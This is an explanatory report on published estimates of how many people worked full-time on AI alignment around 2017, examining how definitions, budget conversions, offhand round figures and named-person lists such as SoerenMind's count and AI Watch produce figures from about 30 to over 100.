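# How many people worked full-time on AI alignment around 2017? The published estimates and how they were made

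## What was being counted in 2017, and why people counted it

AI alignment is research on making advanced AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Estimates of how many people worked on it full-time around 2017 range from about 30 to more than 100. The higher figures mostly come from a broader definition of who counts, or from a different assumption about how fast the field grew.

### The work and the places that did it

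Robert Wiblin illustrated the worry behind the research in a 2017 profile for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with a large social benefit. In his example, a drug company tells its algorithms to reduce the incidence of cancer. They design a compound that does so but also kills people years later, before they are old enough to develop the disease. The system has followed its instruction exactly but produced a result nobody wanted. People feared that if a system were much more capable than its owners, nobody would notice the problem in time or be able to stop the system.

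Between 2016 and 2018, many writers called work on this problem "technical AI safety research", meaning mathematical, conceptual or machine-learning work meant to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Others spoke of "the control problem". Paul Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI, treated safety, control and alignment as increasingly specific problems in *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"* (2016). In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he called an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. An assistant who buys apples in the mistaken belief that the boss likes them is aligned in this sense, and better information would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned. Research on locking a dangerous system in a secure box falls outside the definition because the box only limits the harm the system can do and doesn't prevent it from having bad goals.

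Wiblin made no such distinction and treated "control" and "value alignment" as two names for one problem. His definition would therefore include a specialist in secure boxes, whom Christiano's would exclude. This difference would probably change a total by no more than a few people. The boundaries with strategy research and adjacent research matter more. Strategy research is work on governance, forecasting and policy for advanced AI, such as how to avoid an arms race between countries or when machines might match human abilities. Adjacent research covers topics such as robustness, verification (proving that a program meets its specification), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model) and fairness, when researchers study them for reasons other than risk from advanced AI.

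*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar, 2017) reports that two institutes did almost all the work in 2014. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concentrated on "agent foundations", roughly the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. By the end of 2017 it was widening that programme and looking for software engineers, it told its donors (MIRI, 2017). The other was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (University of Oxford, 2015) describes FHI's work on smarter-than-human AI as both technical and policy research, while Farquhar classed FHI as a strategy centre.

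The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2016 under Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. It worked on value alignment, which Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, explained as training systems to learn what a person really wants instead of relying only on their initial programming. Some safety researchers worked at DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google owns; Google Brain, Google's other deep-learning group; and OpenAI, which started in 2015 with $1 billion in pledges. They were a small part of the staff at all three, so the size of the company is not a useful guide to the size of its safety team.

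Finally, there were academics with grants from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, announced that 37 teams, chosen from almost 300 proposals, would share about $7 million over three years. Their subjects ranged from computer science to law, policy and economics, so the list of grants cannot be used as a list of alignment researchers.

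Farquhar found more than 50 organisations with explicit AI safety programmes in 2016. In a field of 100 people, that is an average of less than two per organisation. MIRI and FHI each had more than two, so many of the others must have had only one person working on the subject, perhaps only part-time.

### Why the number mattered

Most people who wanted a headcount were choosing a career or deciding where to donate. Many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out where time and money do the most good. They used the number to argue about neglectedness, which means how few people or how little money a problem already has. According to this argument, an additional person makes more difference when fewer people already work on the problem.

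80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* puts the argument as a product of three factors:

good done per extra person = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra person)

The factors are scale, solvability and neglectedness. Multiplying them cancels the middle terms and gives the quantity on the left side of the equation. The headcount affects only neglectedness. Adding one person to a field of N people increases its size by 100/N per cent, which is large when N is small.

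The *percentage* increase matters because of diminishing returns. A researcher does as much work in a year in a large field as in a small one, but people tend to take the best opportunities first, so later work tends to achieve less. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt worked out how quickly returns should diminish. Suppose a field contains many separate problems, that their difficulties spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, and that hard problems are on average worth no more than easy ones. Then about as many problems take 10 to 100 units of work as take 100 to 1,000. The second batch brings about the same total benefit as the first but takes ten times as much work. Total benefit therefore grows with the logarithm of the resources spent, and each doubling of the field produces about the same amount of progress.

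Wiblin guessed that doubling the effort would reduce the existing risk from AI by around 1%. If returns are logarithmic, one person joining a field of N people removes 1% × log₂((N + 1)/N) of the risk. That is about 0.047% (one part in 2,100) if 30 people already work in the field, and about 0.0048% (one part in 20,800) if 300 do. The estimated value of a year's work by the same person is therefore almost ten times higher in the smaller field.

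The published estimates for 2017 range from 30 to 100 people. The value of a newcomer is a little over three times higher at the low end of that range than at the high end. This is a difference of about one point on the 80,000 Hours scoring scale, where two points represent a factor of ten. Wiblin put the chance of a serious AI catastrophe within a century at between 1 and 10%, a tenfold range, so the scale of the problem was much less certain than the number of people working on it.

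A different headcount might not have changed AI's neglectedness score. The scale scores annual spending and full-time staff separately, and the rule is to use the lower score. Wiblin gave AI risk an 8 based on $10 million in annual funding. A hundred full-time staff would also score 8. Thirty would score about 9, but the result would still be 8 because the funding score is lower.

For someone choosing a career, the number of people in the field was a more useful measure than its funding. In 2016, 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* had used funding to argue that the field was uncrowded, putting the total at well under $10 million a year. Wiblin also put the number of people at fewer than 100 worldwide, and judged that the field had a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers. If he was right, the funding figure made the field look more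 crowded than it was.

The argument has weaknesses, some of which matter for a field this small. Cotton-Barratt warned that the logarithmic rule can break down near the beginning of a field, which is where alignment was in 2017. The first few researchers may spend years finding out which questions are worth asking, and later researchers may get more done as a result. 80,000 Hours allowed that returns might increase at very small scales, but doubted it. The rule also assumes that a partial solution has partial value. If alignment research is valuable only once the problem is fully solved, the thirtieth researcher and the three-hundredth may contribute about equally. A low headcount is also encouraging only if other people have stayed away for bad reasons, and they may have concluded, correctly, that there was little to be done yet.

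### Four choices behind any count

Anyone who uses a headcount in this way has to define the field consistently. 80,000 Hours warned that scale and neglectedness must describe the same problem, and that narrowly defined problems tend to look better than broad ones. For example, someone who includes the benefits of good regulation when estimating the scale of AI safety, but counts only mathematicians as working on it, will make the field look more neglected than it was.

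The first choice is whether to count only technical work or to include strategy research as well. Counting only technical work would have made little difference at CHAI, but it could have excluded most of the research staff at FHI.

The second choice is whether to count only researchers or everyone on the payroll. Wiblin reckoned that around half the staff of a research organisation work in support roles such as operations, fundraising, communications and management, so including them can double a total. There is a fair case for doing so, since he also thought that some of the largest contributions to solving the problem had come from communicators and project managers. But a reader who sees "100 people working on AI safety" will probably picture 100 researchers.

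The counts also depend on how they treat part-time work. A headcount includes everyone who works on alignment, whatever share of their week they give it. A full-time threshold excludes anyone who divides the week between alignment and something else. Full-time equivalents (FTE) add up the fractions, so two half-time researchers count as one. The three measures give the same number at an institute where everyone works full-time on alignment, but they differ at universities, where a professor with an FLI grant also teaches and runs other projects. Farquhar used fractions for the companies, by asking researchers how they divided their time, and for organisations with only a partial focus on AI safety, by estimating the relevant share from their list of projects.

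The last choice is whether to count adjacent research. Farquhar included projects that described themselves as AI safety, or that people in the field pointed out to him as such, and he left out anyone who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons. Two people could therefore write the same paper on verifying neural networks and only one would count, because their motives differed. 80,000 Hours likewise scored only "direct effort" and allowed for the rest under solvability, reasoning that extra direct effort will achieve less if outsiders have already tried many of the promising approaches. The rule is workable, but it leaves out a body of researchers much larger than the field itself, and people disagree about whether it should.

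A hypothetical institute has ten people. Two are full-time technical alignment researchers. Two more, a professor and a doctoral student, spend half their time on alignment and half on unrelated work elsewhere. One person does strategy research full-time. One verifies aircraft software full-time and has no interest in advanced AI. The other four work full-time running the office, accounts, website and fundraising.

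| Who counts | Full-time only | FTE | Headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment researchers | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Technical and strategy researchers | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Technical, strategy and adjacent researchers | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Everyone on the staff | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The answers range from 2 to 10, which is proportionally wider than the range from 30 to 100, even though nobody is mistaken about who works there or what they do. Intermediate rules give other answers. For example, technical alignment accounts for 3 of the 5 full-time equivalents in research, so one could add three-fifths of the four support workers to its count, for a total of 5.4.

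The 3 is most useful to someone deciding whether to become a technical researcher, because it measures the work already going into the problem they would join. A donor who wants to know what the institute costs to run needs the 9. The figure 4 appears three times in the table, each time under a different rule and for a different set of people, so two estimates of the whole field could match exactly and still count different things.

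## Estimates built from budgets

Budgets are easier to find than staff lists, and Seb Farquhar used them to measure the field in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, which the Centre for Effective Altruism published on 1 February 2017. He thought funding was a little more objective than other measures, but acknowledged that the number of people working in the field might matter more. His survey gives staff numbers for four research groups but no total for the field, so calculating a total from the budgets also requires an estimate of the cost per researcher.

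### What the survey covered

Farquhar included the budgets of organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, the risk that a system far more capable than people causes human extinction or some equally permanent disaster. He left out adjacent research and near-term AI policy.

In practice, a grant from FLI was enough for a project to count toward Farquhar's technical total. The total includes a Carnegie Mellon project on faster verification of AI-based cyber-physical systems (machinery controlled by software) and a Melbourne project on the security of machine-learning systems. The researchers might well have done this work with other funding. The total therefore includes some adjacent research because FLI funded it, but omits similar work funded by government grants.

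Farquhar tried to count money in the year when people did the work it paid for. FLI awarded its grants in 2015, but university bureaucracy usually delays money by several months, so he assumed that the recipients spent nothing that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. He also tried to count money only once when it passed through several organisations. For example, Elon Musk and the foundation Open Philanthropy funded the Strategic AI Research Centre through FLI, and Farquhar listed it only as an FHI project. He probably still counted at least one small grant twice. He called MIRI the only non-profit doing technical research and put its budget at $1.75m, but his figure for non-profit technical research in 2016 is $1.84m. The extra $0.09m is an FLI grant to MIRI, which MIRI's budget presumably already included.

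His figures are as follows, with ethics and outreach combined.

| Spending ($ million) | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research in universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical research in industry | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research in non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy research | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics and outreach | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 1.26 |
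| Rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | undecided |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

Spending roughly doubled in 2015, mostly because MIRI grew and companies began to pay for safety research. It doubled again in 2016 with the FLI grants and more hiring at DeepMind. Technical research accounted for 71% of spending that year. Most of the forecast rise in ethics and outreach spending comes from two university programmes, at Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon, which Farquhar expected to spend $0.5m each.

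Farquhar counted more than 50 organisations in 2016, but his itemised budgets cover 45 programmes at a little over 30 organisations. Either he left some of the 50 out of the totals or his count of organisations is too high.

### Two totals for 2017

Farquhar's chart for 2017 is headed $10.5m, but his table totals $9.09m. Wiblin's figure of $9m for the same year matches the table.

All three surviving copies of *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* have the $10.5m heading. The Centre for Effective Altruism's text is dated 1 February, and AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, posted its copy on 20 February. The third copy, which Farquhar updated on 7 February after comments from Cotton-Barratt, has the $9.09m table as well as the heading. The copies therefore don't suggest that Farquhar published one forecast and later corrected it. The totals for 2014, 2015 and 2016 are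 the same in all three, and the wording differs only slightly. For instance, AI Impacts' copy includes FLI among the organisations that lost researchers to industry, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's doesn't.

Most of the gap comes from one organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which offers training in reasoning. CFAR had not published its estimates for 2017, so Farquhar left its entry in the table undecided. For the charts only, he assumed it would spend $1m. Adding this to the table's total gives $10.09m, and he did not explain the remaining $0.41m. The lower total is the better starting point for a count of alignment researchers, because it excludes CFAR's spending on training people in general reasoning.

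Both totals are uncertain. Farquhar called the 2017 data "a very loose guess", and he had not asked the research centres how fast they could grow. He also left out FLI's next round of grants and a centre that the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio was planning. These omissions could make the totals too low, but slow hiring could make them too high. In its September 2016 appeal to donors, MIRI (2016) expected to spend slightly less than the $1.825m it had projected for that year, because it had taken on fewer new researchers than expected.

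### Staff at the end of 2016

According to Farquhar, MIRI had the largest technical group at the end of 2016, with seven research fellows. DeepMind probably came next, with three to four FTE researchers, most of whom had only just joined. He added that OpenAI and Google Brain "probably have 0.5-1.5 FTEs".

The wording leaves it unclear whether this range is for each company or for both together, but Farquhar's itemised budgets suggest it is for each. He allotted $0.45m to OpenAI and $0.15m to Google Brain in 2016, and assumed that a researcher in industry cost $300,000 a year. That works out at 1.5 people at OpenAI and 0.5 at Google Brain, the two ends of the range. If the range is for each company, the two had about two FTE between them, and the four groups together had 12 or 13.

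The figure for MIRI is much firmer than the others because MIRI itself reported seven technical research staff in September 2016, although one of them was an assistant research fellow. Farquhar warned in a footnote that the DeepMind figure came from anecdotal information about hiring, which the company had not confirmed. For industry in general, he relied partly on researchers who worked elsewhere. Because the teams were so small, one wrong guess about how someone divided their week could change a company's figure by half.

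### From dollars to researchers

Farquhar did not convert his spending totals into numbers of people, so the following calculation is not his. MIRI spent about $1.75m in 2016 and had seven researchers, or about $250,000 per researcher. This is much more than a salary because it includes offices, operations staff and events. Dividing the whole field's spending by $250,000 gives an estimate of the number of researchers, assuming other organisations had similar overheads. An alternative divisor is Farquhar's figure of $300,000 per industry researcher, which also includes overheads and computing.

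| Spending to convert | People at $250,000 each | People at $300,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, whole field ($6.56m) | 26 | 22 |
| 2016, technical research only ($4.66m) | 19 | 16 |
| 2017, total in the table ($9.09m) | 36 | 30 |
| 2017, total on the chart ($10.5m) | 42 | 35 |
| 2017, technical research only ($5.66m) | 23 | 19 |

MIRI's plans suggest that $250,000 per researcher was about right for MIRI. It hoped to grow to between 13 and 17 technical researchers on a budget of $3m to $4m, which is around $235,000 each. But the rate depends on who counts as a researcher. The count of seven researchers leaves out MIRI's six research associates and interns. If they are included, the cost falls to about $135,000 per person, and the field's 2016 spending would pay for 49 people instead of 26. The count also leaves out MIRI's director, who did some technical research but was mainly an administrator.

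The $300,000 rate was probably too low for Google. Metz (2018), in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, reported that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could make between $300,000 and $500,000 a year in salary and stock, before overheads. A New York Times estimate in *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* put DeepMind's staffing costs at around $345,000 per employee. OpenAI spent less per employee. Metz found that it spent about $11m in its first year and employed 52 people in 2016, or roughly $210,000 each, though some joined partway through the year and would have cost more over a full one.

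Farquhar estimated the companies' spending on safety by estimating the number of people and multiplying by $300,000. Dividing his industry figure by $300,000 therefore only returns his original guess of 5.3 FTE for 2016. If the true cost per person was $400,000, his spending total is too low, but his headcount is unaffected.

For the same reason, no single rate per person works for the whole table. At $250,000 per person, the industry money would fund 6.4 people, one more than Farquhar had in mind. At $300,000, MIRI's budget would fund 5.8 researchers, but MIRI had seven.

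### What distorts the conversion

Strategy, ethics, outreach and training make up 29% of the 2016 total, so only about 19 of the 26 people in the table are technical alignment researchers. In the forecast for 2017, that share rises to 38%. The total therefore grows from 26 people to 36, but the number of technical researchers grows only to about 23.

High pay in industry also exaggerates growth. Farquhar noted that several key researchers had moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI, and that moving from a lightly funded non-profit to OpenAI could raise a person's cost in his figures about tenfold. Suppose someone who cost a non-profit $30,000 a year moves to OpenAI, where Farquhar's method puts the cost at $300,000. The field's spending rises by $270,000, which at MIRI's rate looks like one more researcher, even though the number of researchers hasn't changed.

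Timing affects the figures in two ways. Farquhar applied one spending schedule to all the FLI grants, which he acknowledged would be wrong for individual projects. If the recipients spent a tenth of their $7 million a year later than he assumed, his total for 2016 is $0.7 million too high, equivalent to almost three researchers at MIRI's rate. At DeepMind, most of the safety team arrived right at the end of 2016, but Farquhar's $1 million budget for that year is enough to employ more than three people for the whole year. His industry figure is therefore more useful for estimating the number of staff at the start of 2017 than for measuring the work done in 2016.

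A few other errors would make the estimate too low. Some small strategy groups, including one at Yale on the global politics of AI, worked for little or no pay, so they barely appear in the budgets. Farquhar also thought he might have missed some organisations. And large companies could have been doing a good deal of safety work that he didn't count. His figure for DeepMind was about $1m, based on three or four researchers at $300,000 each, but DeepMind's staff and related costs in 2016 were $137m, according to Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research*. If another 1% of that money had gone to safety research that nobody mentioned to Farquhar, his figure would have been less than half the true one.

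### A separate rate for each sector

Estimating each sector separately avoids some of these problems. MIRI had seven technical researchers in 2016, and Farquhar's estimate for industry comes to about five, so only the universities require a new assumption about costs. If they spent as much per technical researcher as MIRI did, their $1.22m would pay for another five people, bringing the technical total to 17.

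But MIRI's rate covers the costs of a whole organisation, while a grant to a professor may mostly fund one doctoral student. FLI's 37 teams received an average of $189,000 each. On Farquhar's schedule, an average team spent about $70,000 of this in 2016. If $70,000 was enough to support one person full-time, the universities had about 17 people and the technical total was closer to 30.

The same method gives between 21 and 36 technical researchers for 2017: eight at MIRI, seven in industry, and six to 21 in universities. Strategy research would add about nine more at MIRI's cost per researcher. The width of the range comes entirely from uncertainty about the cost of a university researcher. Farquhar never had to estimate that cost because he started with grants, rather than people, for universities.

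## Round figures published without a list of names

In 2017, a reader could take a round number from a career guide instead of working from budgets. Three such numbers still circulate: fewer than 100, about 50 and about 30. None of them came with a list of names or a full calculation. They cover different years and different groups of people, so all three could be right.

### Fewer than 100

The highest figure comes from Wiblin's 2017 profile for 80,000 Hours, in which he estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. In his summary, he described them as "directly working on the problem". The profile probably dates from after 1 February, when Farquhar published the spending data that Wiblin seems to have used. It was online by 6 June, when Wiblin mentioned having written it in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin,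 2017), an interview with an AI policy researcher at FHI.

Wiblin attached the same footnote to the headcount and to his $9 million spending figure. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* can't be the only source for the headcount, because it covers the staff of only four research groups. Wiblin, or someone he consulted, must have supplied the rest.

Wiblin had certainly consulted people who could do so, including Bostrom at FHI, Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, and Jan Leike, a researcher at DeepMind. He also spoke to Daniel Dewey, whose full-time job was finding researchers and funding opportunities in the field, and to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the field's largest donors. 80,000 Hours also kept a list of every organisation it knew to be working on AI safety. Wiblin did not attribute the figure to any of these people, and he warned that the profile probably still had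 gaps.

"Fewer than 100" is an upper limit that fits 30 people as well as 95, and Wiblin gave no central estimate. He may have chosen 100 because it has the same neglectedness score as the $10 million a year in his scoring table, a figure he had rounded up from $9 million.

The word "directly" gives some idea of whom Wiblin counted. He named technical and strategic research as ways to work on the problem, and described publicising it as an indirect contribution. His figure therefore almost certainly includes strategy researchers and probably leaves out campaigners. It is less clear whether it includes support staff, because he discussed them separately from research, under "complementary roles", and did not say whether they worked on the problem directly. Five years later, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* (2022) explicitly separated the two groups,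 with about 400 people in direct work and another 800 or so in complementary roles. If Wiblin used "directly" in the same way, his figure excludes support staff.

The maximum probably holds whether or not support staff are counted. The budgets suggest between 21 and 36 technical researchers in 2017 and about nine strategy researchers, or 45 at most. Adding one support worker per researcher brings the total to 90.

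Part-time work casts more doubt on the figure, since Wiblin did not say that people had to work on the problem full-time. FLI's grants alone went to 37 teams, and three part-time members on each would make 111 people. "Fewer than 100" is therefore fairly safe as an estimate of full-time equivalents, but doubtful as a count of everyone who did some of the work.

### About 50

The figure of 50 comes from Kelsey Piper's Vox article *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (21 December 2018). Piper wrote that "around 50 people in the world work full time on technical AI safety", and later mentioned "50 or so researchers". She introduced the number with "it has been estimated" and did not say who had made the estimate or when.

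Piper's definition is narrower than Wiblin's because it requires full-time work and covers only technical research. She mentioned separately that a few people worked full-time on AI forecasting, and that many others worked on algorithmic bias, robustness and interpretability. She said some of the latter group's research might help to prevent a disaster. Her 50 therefore excludes strategy research and adjacent research. Adding about nine strategy researchers gives about 60, still well below Wiblin's maximum.

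### About 30

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave the lowest figure for 2017, about 30 researchers, in a 2022 Twitter thread. He wrote that the field had since grown to about 100. He was arguing that AI safety had not become saturated, and he compared the 100 with more than 100,000 researchers working on AI capabilities.

Todd estimated 100 by multiplying about ten groups by about ten researchers each. This method leaves out people who work alone, and it can easily miss a professor with two students. If he estimated the 30 for 2017 in the same way, it covers the staff of a few recognised groups and not many of the academics with FLI grants.

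Todd later said that he had written the thread off the top of his head and had missed the last year of growth. By then he was using a figure of 300 technical researchers for 2022, though he thought it more likely to be too high than too low. The missing year explains only a little of the difference, because growth from 30 to 100 over five years is about 27% a year, and another year at that rate would have brought the 100 to 127. Most of the rise to 300 must come from a wider or more careful count. He did not revise the 2017 figure, but he had produced it in the same offhand way, and it could be too low for the same reason.

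Even so, Todd's estimate of 30 is within the range that the budgets suggest. It is also compatible with Piper's 50 if the field grew by two-thirds between the two dates. Or the field may have grown more slowly, and Todd's estimate was a little low and Piper's source's a little high.

### Numbers for something else

Some figures from the time could be mistaken for counts of safety researchers. In 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, an interview from July 2017, Amodei put OpenAI's staff at about 55. That figure included everyone at the company, where Farquhar counted one or two safety researchers. A reader could have counted all 55 because Wiblin described OpenAI's founding goal as research into how to make AI safe.

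Brundage described the field's size without a number, telling Wiblin in June 2017 that "a lot of postdocs and graduate students" were by then working specifically on AI safety. The field sounds different in Wiblin's profile because the two men were making different comparisons. Wiblin compared safety with the billions of dollars that companies spent on making AI more powerful, while Brundage compared it with AI policy, his own subject, which he thought was several years behind and needed more people. Brundage also included graduate students, whom a count of full-time researchers could easily leave out.

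### How the figures travelled

Wiblin tied his spending figure to 2017 but wrote the headcount in the present tense, so the headcount has no date when it is quoted alone. The news site American Security Today reprinted the entire profile, and its readers can still work out the year from the sentence about spending.

A 2021 presentation gave the same maximum, fewer than 100, but counted only people working full-time on technical AI alignment. The presenter may have repeated Wiblin's figure or made a new estimate. The two figures don't show how much the field grew, because it could have tripled between 2017 and 2021 and stayed below 100 throughout.

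At least one later list of estimates wrongly dates Piper's figure to 2020, although a copy of the article from 27 December 2018 already contains it. The mistake may have come from the EA Handbook (2020), a reading list for people new to effective altruism, which posted a link to the article under its original title on 10 November 2020. On a graph of the estimates, the error makes the field look almost two years slower to reach 50 people.

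A reader of Todd's newsletter recalled, without giving a source, that 80,000 Hours "used to say 200 people" in about 2021. That number would fall between the organisation's figures for 2017 and 2022. Its estimates have changed as shown below. The August 2022 figure comes from its profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, and the latest comes from *How we rank the world's most pressing problems*, part of its current career guide.

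| Published | People | Who counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Fewer than 100 | Those working directly on the problem |
| August 2022 | About 300 | Those working directly on reducing the risk of an AI-related existential catastrophe, about two-thirds of them in technical research |
| December 2022 | About 400 | The same definition, with about three-quarters in technical research |
| Current guide | About 1,000 | Those working on AI alignment and control |

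Only some of the increase in these figures is growth in the field. 80,000 Hours explained that the change from 300 to 400 came from a better estimate of the same field. The first estimate took three or four hours of work, and the second took about two days. The current figure covers a narrower subject than the two before it, so the growth since 2022 is probably larger than the increase in the table.

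### What insiders could know

At the end of 2016, MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain had only 12 or 13 technical safety researchers between them. Someone who went to the same workshops could have met them all, and would have known that the field had more than five full-time researchers and fewer than 500. An informed guess is good evidence at that level of precision. Todd still relied on this method years later, when he told the newsletter reader "from knowing the orgs in the field" that the number working on misalignment was in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands.

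The difference between 30 and 50 is much harder to judge from memory. A member of CHAI made a quick mental count of its Berkeley branch for 2018 and got the equivalent of 8 to 11 alignment researchers. The count was uncertain partly because new doctoral students had joined in August, and an outsider would be less certain still. Someone at CHAI also commented that most people would not know how many interns or new doctoral students it took each year. The commenter was not confident of naming everyone on OpenAI's safety team.

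Insiders who know the same people can also disagree about which of them count. One tally from around 2020 listed 34 people under AI safety at FHI. In 2022, a critic of that tally put the institute's AI safety research group at four, and noted that its staff included many philosophers and specialists in biological risks. Staff changes may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from different definitions. FHI was one of the largest groups in 2017, so a similar disagreement then could have changed a total for the whole field by a third or more.

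The 2022 estimate by 80,000 Hours was made more carefully, but it still varied widely depending on the data used. One person applied the same definition to three sets of data and got averages of 196, 267 and 580 full-time equivalents in technical safety. The highest figure was adapted from an earlier estimate that counted a share of academic computer science. University researchers were also the main uncertainty in the 2017 budgets, and they are the people someone guessing from memory is most likely to miss.

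A guess will be too low if the writer forgets people or wants the field to look neglected. All three writers were arguing that AI safety needed more people or more attention. Wiblin was recruiting, and Todd was answering people who thought there was no room for newcomers. Piper, who disclosed that she had donated to MIRI in 2017 and 2018, compared the field to a world in which only 50 or so researchers worked full-time on a plan to stop climate change. One commenter responding to the 2022 estimate warned that playing up neglectedness could backfire, because it ignores researchers whose work is technically indistinguishable from the work that counts and may give people who are starting to worry about AI the impression that they don't belong.

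The lack of precision also has an innocent explanation. 80,000 Hours judged that refining its 2022 estimate would not change anyone's decision, because a field of 400 people was about as neglected as a field of 300. Similarly, the difference between 40 people and 50 mattered little to a reader choosing a career in 2017. If Wiblin had wanted to make the field look as small as possible, he could have divided his $9 million figure by MIRI's cost per researcher and written "fewer than 40".

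## Counts made from lists of named people

Some people counted named researchers instead of relying on a general impression of the field. The count closest to 2017 dates from September 2018, when SoerenMind, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, counted 37 researchers with a safety focus, plus the researchers at MIRI and 38 people who worked on safety part-time. Later counts started from a public database of people in AI safety, or from the names on posts and papers.

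### The count of September 2018

SoerenMind reported the count in reply to a question about how much money and how many researchers went into AI capabilities and AI safety in 2018. Another user guessed that there were about 10,000 capabilities researchers, and would have been surprised if the true number was more than ten times higher or lower. SoerenMind could give a much more exact number for safety because the field was small enough to list in a spreadsheet, which members of 80,000 Hours' Google group on AI safety could see and which SoerenMind offered to email to others. The public comment gives only the totals, so most readers could not check who was on the list.

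If the 37 worked on safety full-time, as the contrast with the part-timers suggests, the total depends on how much time the other 38 spent on it. They add 9.5 FTE at a quarter of their time and 19 at half. SoerenMind gave no number for MIRI, which had seven technical researchers in 2016 and was hiring. Seven is probably too low for 2018, but it serves as a minimum.

| Counting rule | Without MIRI | With seven researchers at MIRI |
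|---|---|---|
| Full-time only | 37 | 44 |
| FTE, part-timers at a quarter of their time | 46.5 | 53.5 |
| FTE, part-timers at half their time | 56 | 63 |
| Headcount | 75 | 82 |

If MIRI had 13 researchers by then, the full-time total would be 50, the figure Piper published three months later without citing a source. SoerenMind's spreadsheet could be that source, but there is no direct evidence of a link. The headcount is also compatible with Wiblin's "fewer than 100".

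SoerenMind described the people on the list as having "at least PhD level" and as mostly aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work as well as a person. "At least PhD level" could mean only people who already had a doctorate, or could include doctoral students. Either way, it excludes most interns, master's students and self-taught researchers, as well as engineers without a doctorate who build and run experiments. The word "mostly" suggests that SoerenMind made some exceptions.

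SoerenMind may have listed MIRI separately because of the threshold, but did not explain the choice. By the end of 2017 MIRI was looking for software engineers, and many good candidates would not have had a PhD. Outsiders also found it hard to tell how many people worked there. When Gavin Leech, a doctoral student, made his own count in 2020, people connected to MIRI told him it had many more staff than its team page listed.

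The total for 2017 was probably lower. Farquhar had forecast that spending on technical research would rise by 21% in 2017, and total spending by 39%. If the number of people grew by 21% to 39% between September 2017 and September 2018, the 54 to 63 FTE at the end of that period imply about 39 to 52 at the start. This is a little above the 21 to 36 technical researchers that the budgets suggest. Strategy researchers could account for the difference, since SoerenMind did not say whether the list included them.

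Users in the same discussion disagreed about whether readers could repeat the count. One thought it was probably possible to "just literally count the researchers by hand". The CHAI member who was not confident of naming everyone on OpenAI's safety team doubted that the average reader could do this. The first user then acknowledged not having considered another method, in which one person at each organisation gives an approximate number and someone adds them up. This would include teams that outsiders cannot see but, like Todd's sum of ten groups, would miss people working alone.

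### AI Watch

A public list of names already existed by the time of SoerenMind's count. Issa Rice began developing AI Watch, a website that tracks people and organisations in AI safety, on 23 October 2017. Rice wrote on the site's *About* page that it had no firm criteria for inclusion, only "best guesses" about who should be on it.

Rice generally looked for people who had produced something public and original about AI safety, such as a paper, a book, a blog post, a Facebook post or a substantial comment on someone else's post. Rice also checked lists of workshop participants and noticed whose names came up often in discussions. Someone could qualify for the list after a few evenings of work. Rice acknowledged that a couple of blog posts was "a fairly low bar" but thought that tags could separate the minor contributors from the rest.

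The database also includes people who did no research. Rice added office managers at safety organisations, despite some doubts, but left out funders because another website covered them. At organisations that worked on several catastrophic risks, or that were trying to build AGI, Rice tried to add only the safety staff. If they couldn't be identified, Rice added everyone. This could greatly inflate the count at a company such as OpenAI, where few of the staff worked on safety.

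A count for 2017 also requires dates, because it should include only people who had started by then and had not yet left. Contributors to AI Watch found positions on archived team pages, LinkedIn, blogs and Facebook, which often did not give dates. The site's table by year shows how many positions began and ended each year, not how many people were working. Rice wrote above it that most positions had no start or end date, so the table would "only be useful in the future".

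Start dates in the database can also be too late. Five people at the Future of Life Foundation have the same start date, 18 October 2023, the day the Internet Archive saved the foundation's home page. The contributor evidently knew only that they were there by then. If someone used a team page saved in 2018 to enter a researcher who had started in 2017, the researcher would appear to have started in 2018.

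A count of positions can also include the same person more than once. The founder of one AI safety start-up appears twice at the same company, as part-time chief executive from December 2021 and full-time chief executive from March 2022, and neither entry has an end date. AI Watch contributors had a standard check for this problem, and another for people who appear under two versions of their name, such as Alex and Alexander. These checks flag possible errors, but someone still has to look up each one.

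The gaps are particularly serious for earlier years. Rice believed that the database covered the main safety organisations and that the people missing were mostly independent researchers, interns and former employees. Someone who worked on alignment in 2017 and left soon afterwards is therefore more likely to be missing than someone who stayed, so the tables by year give no usable total for 2017. The archived team pages are a better source for that year because they at least show who was on the staff on a known date.

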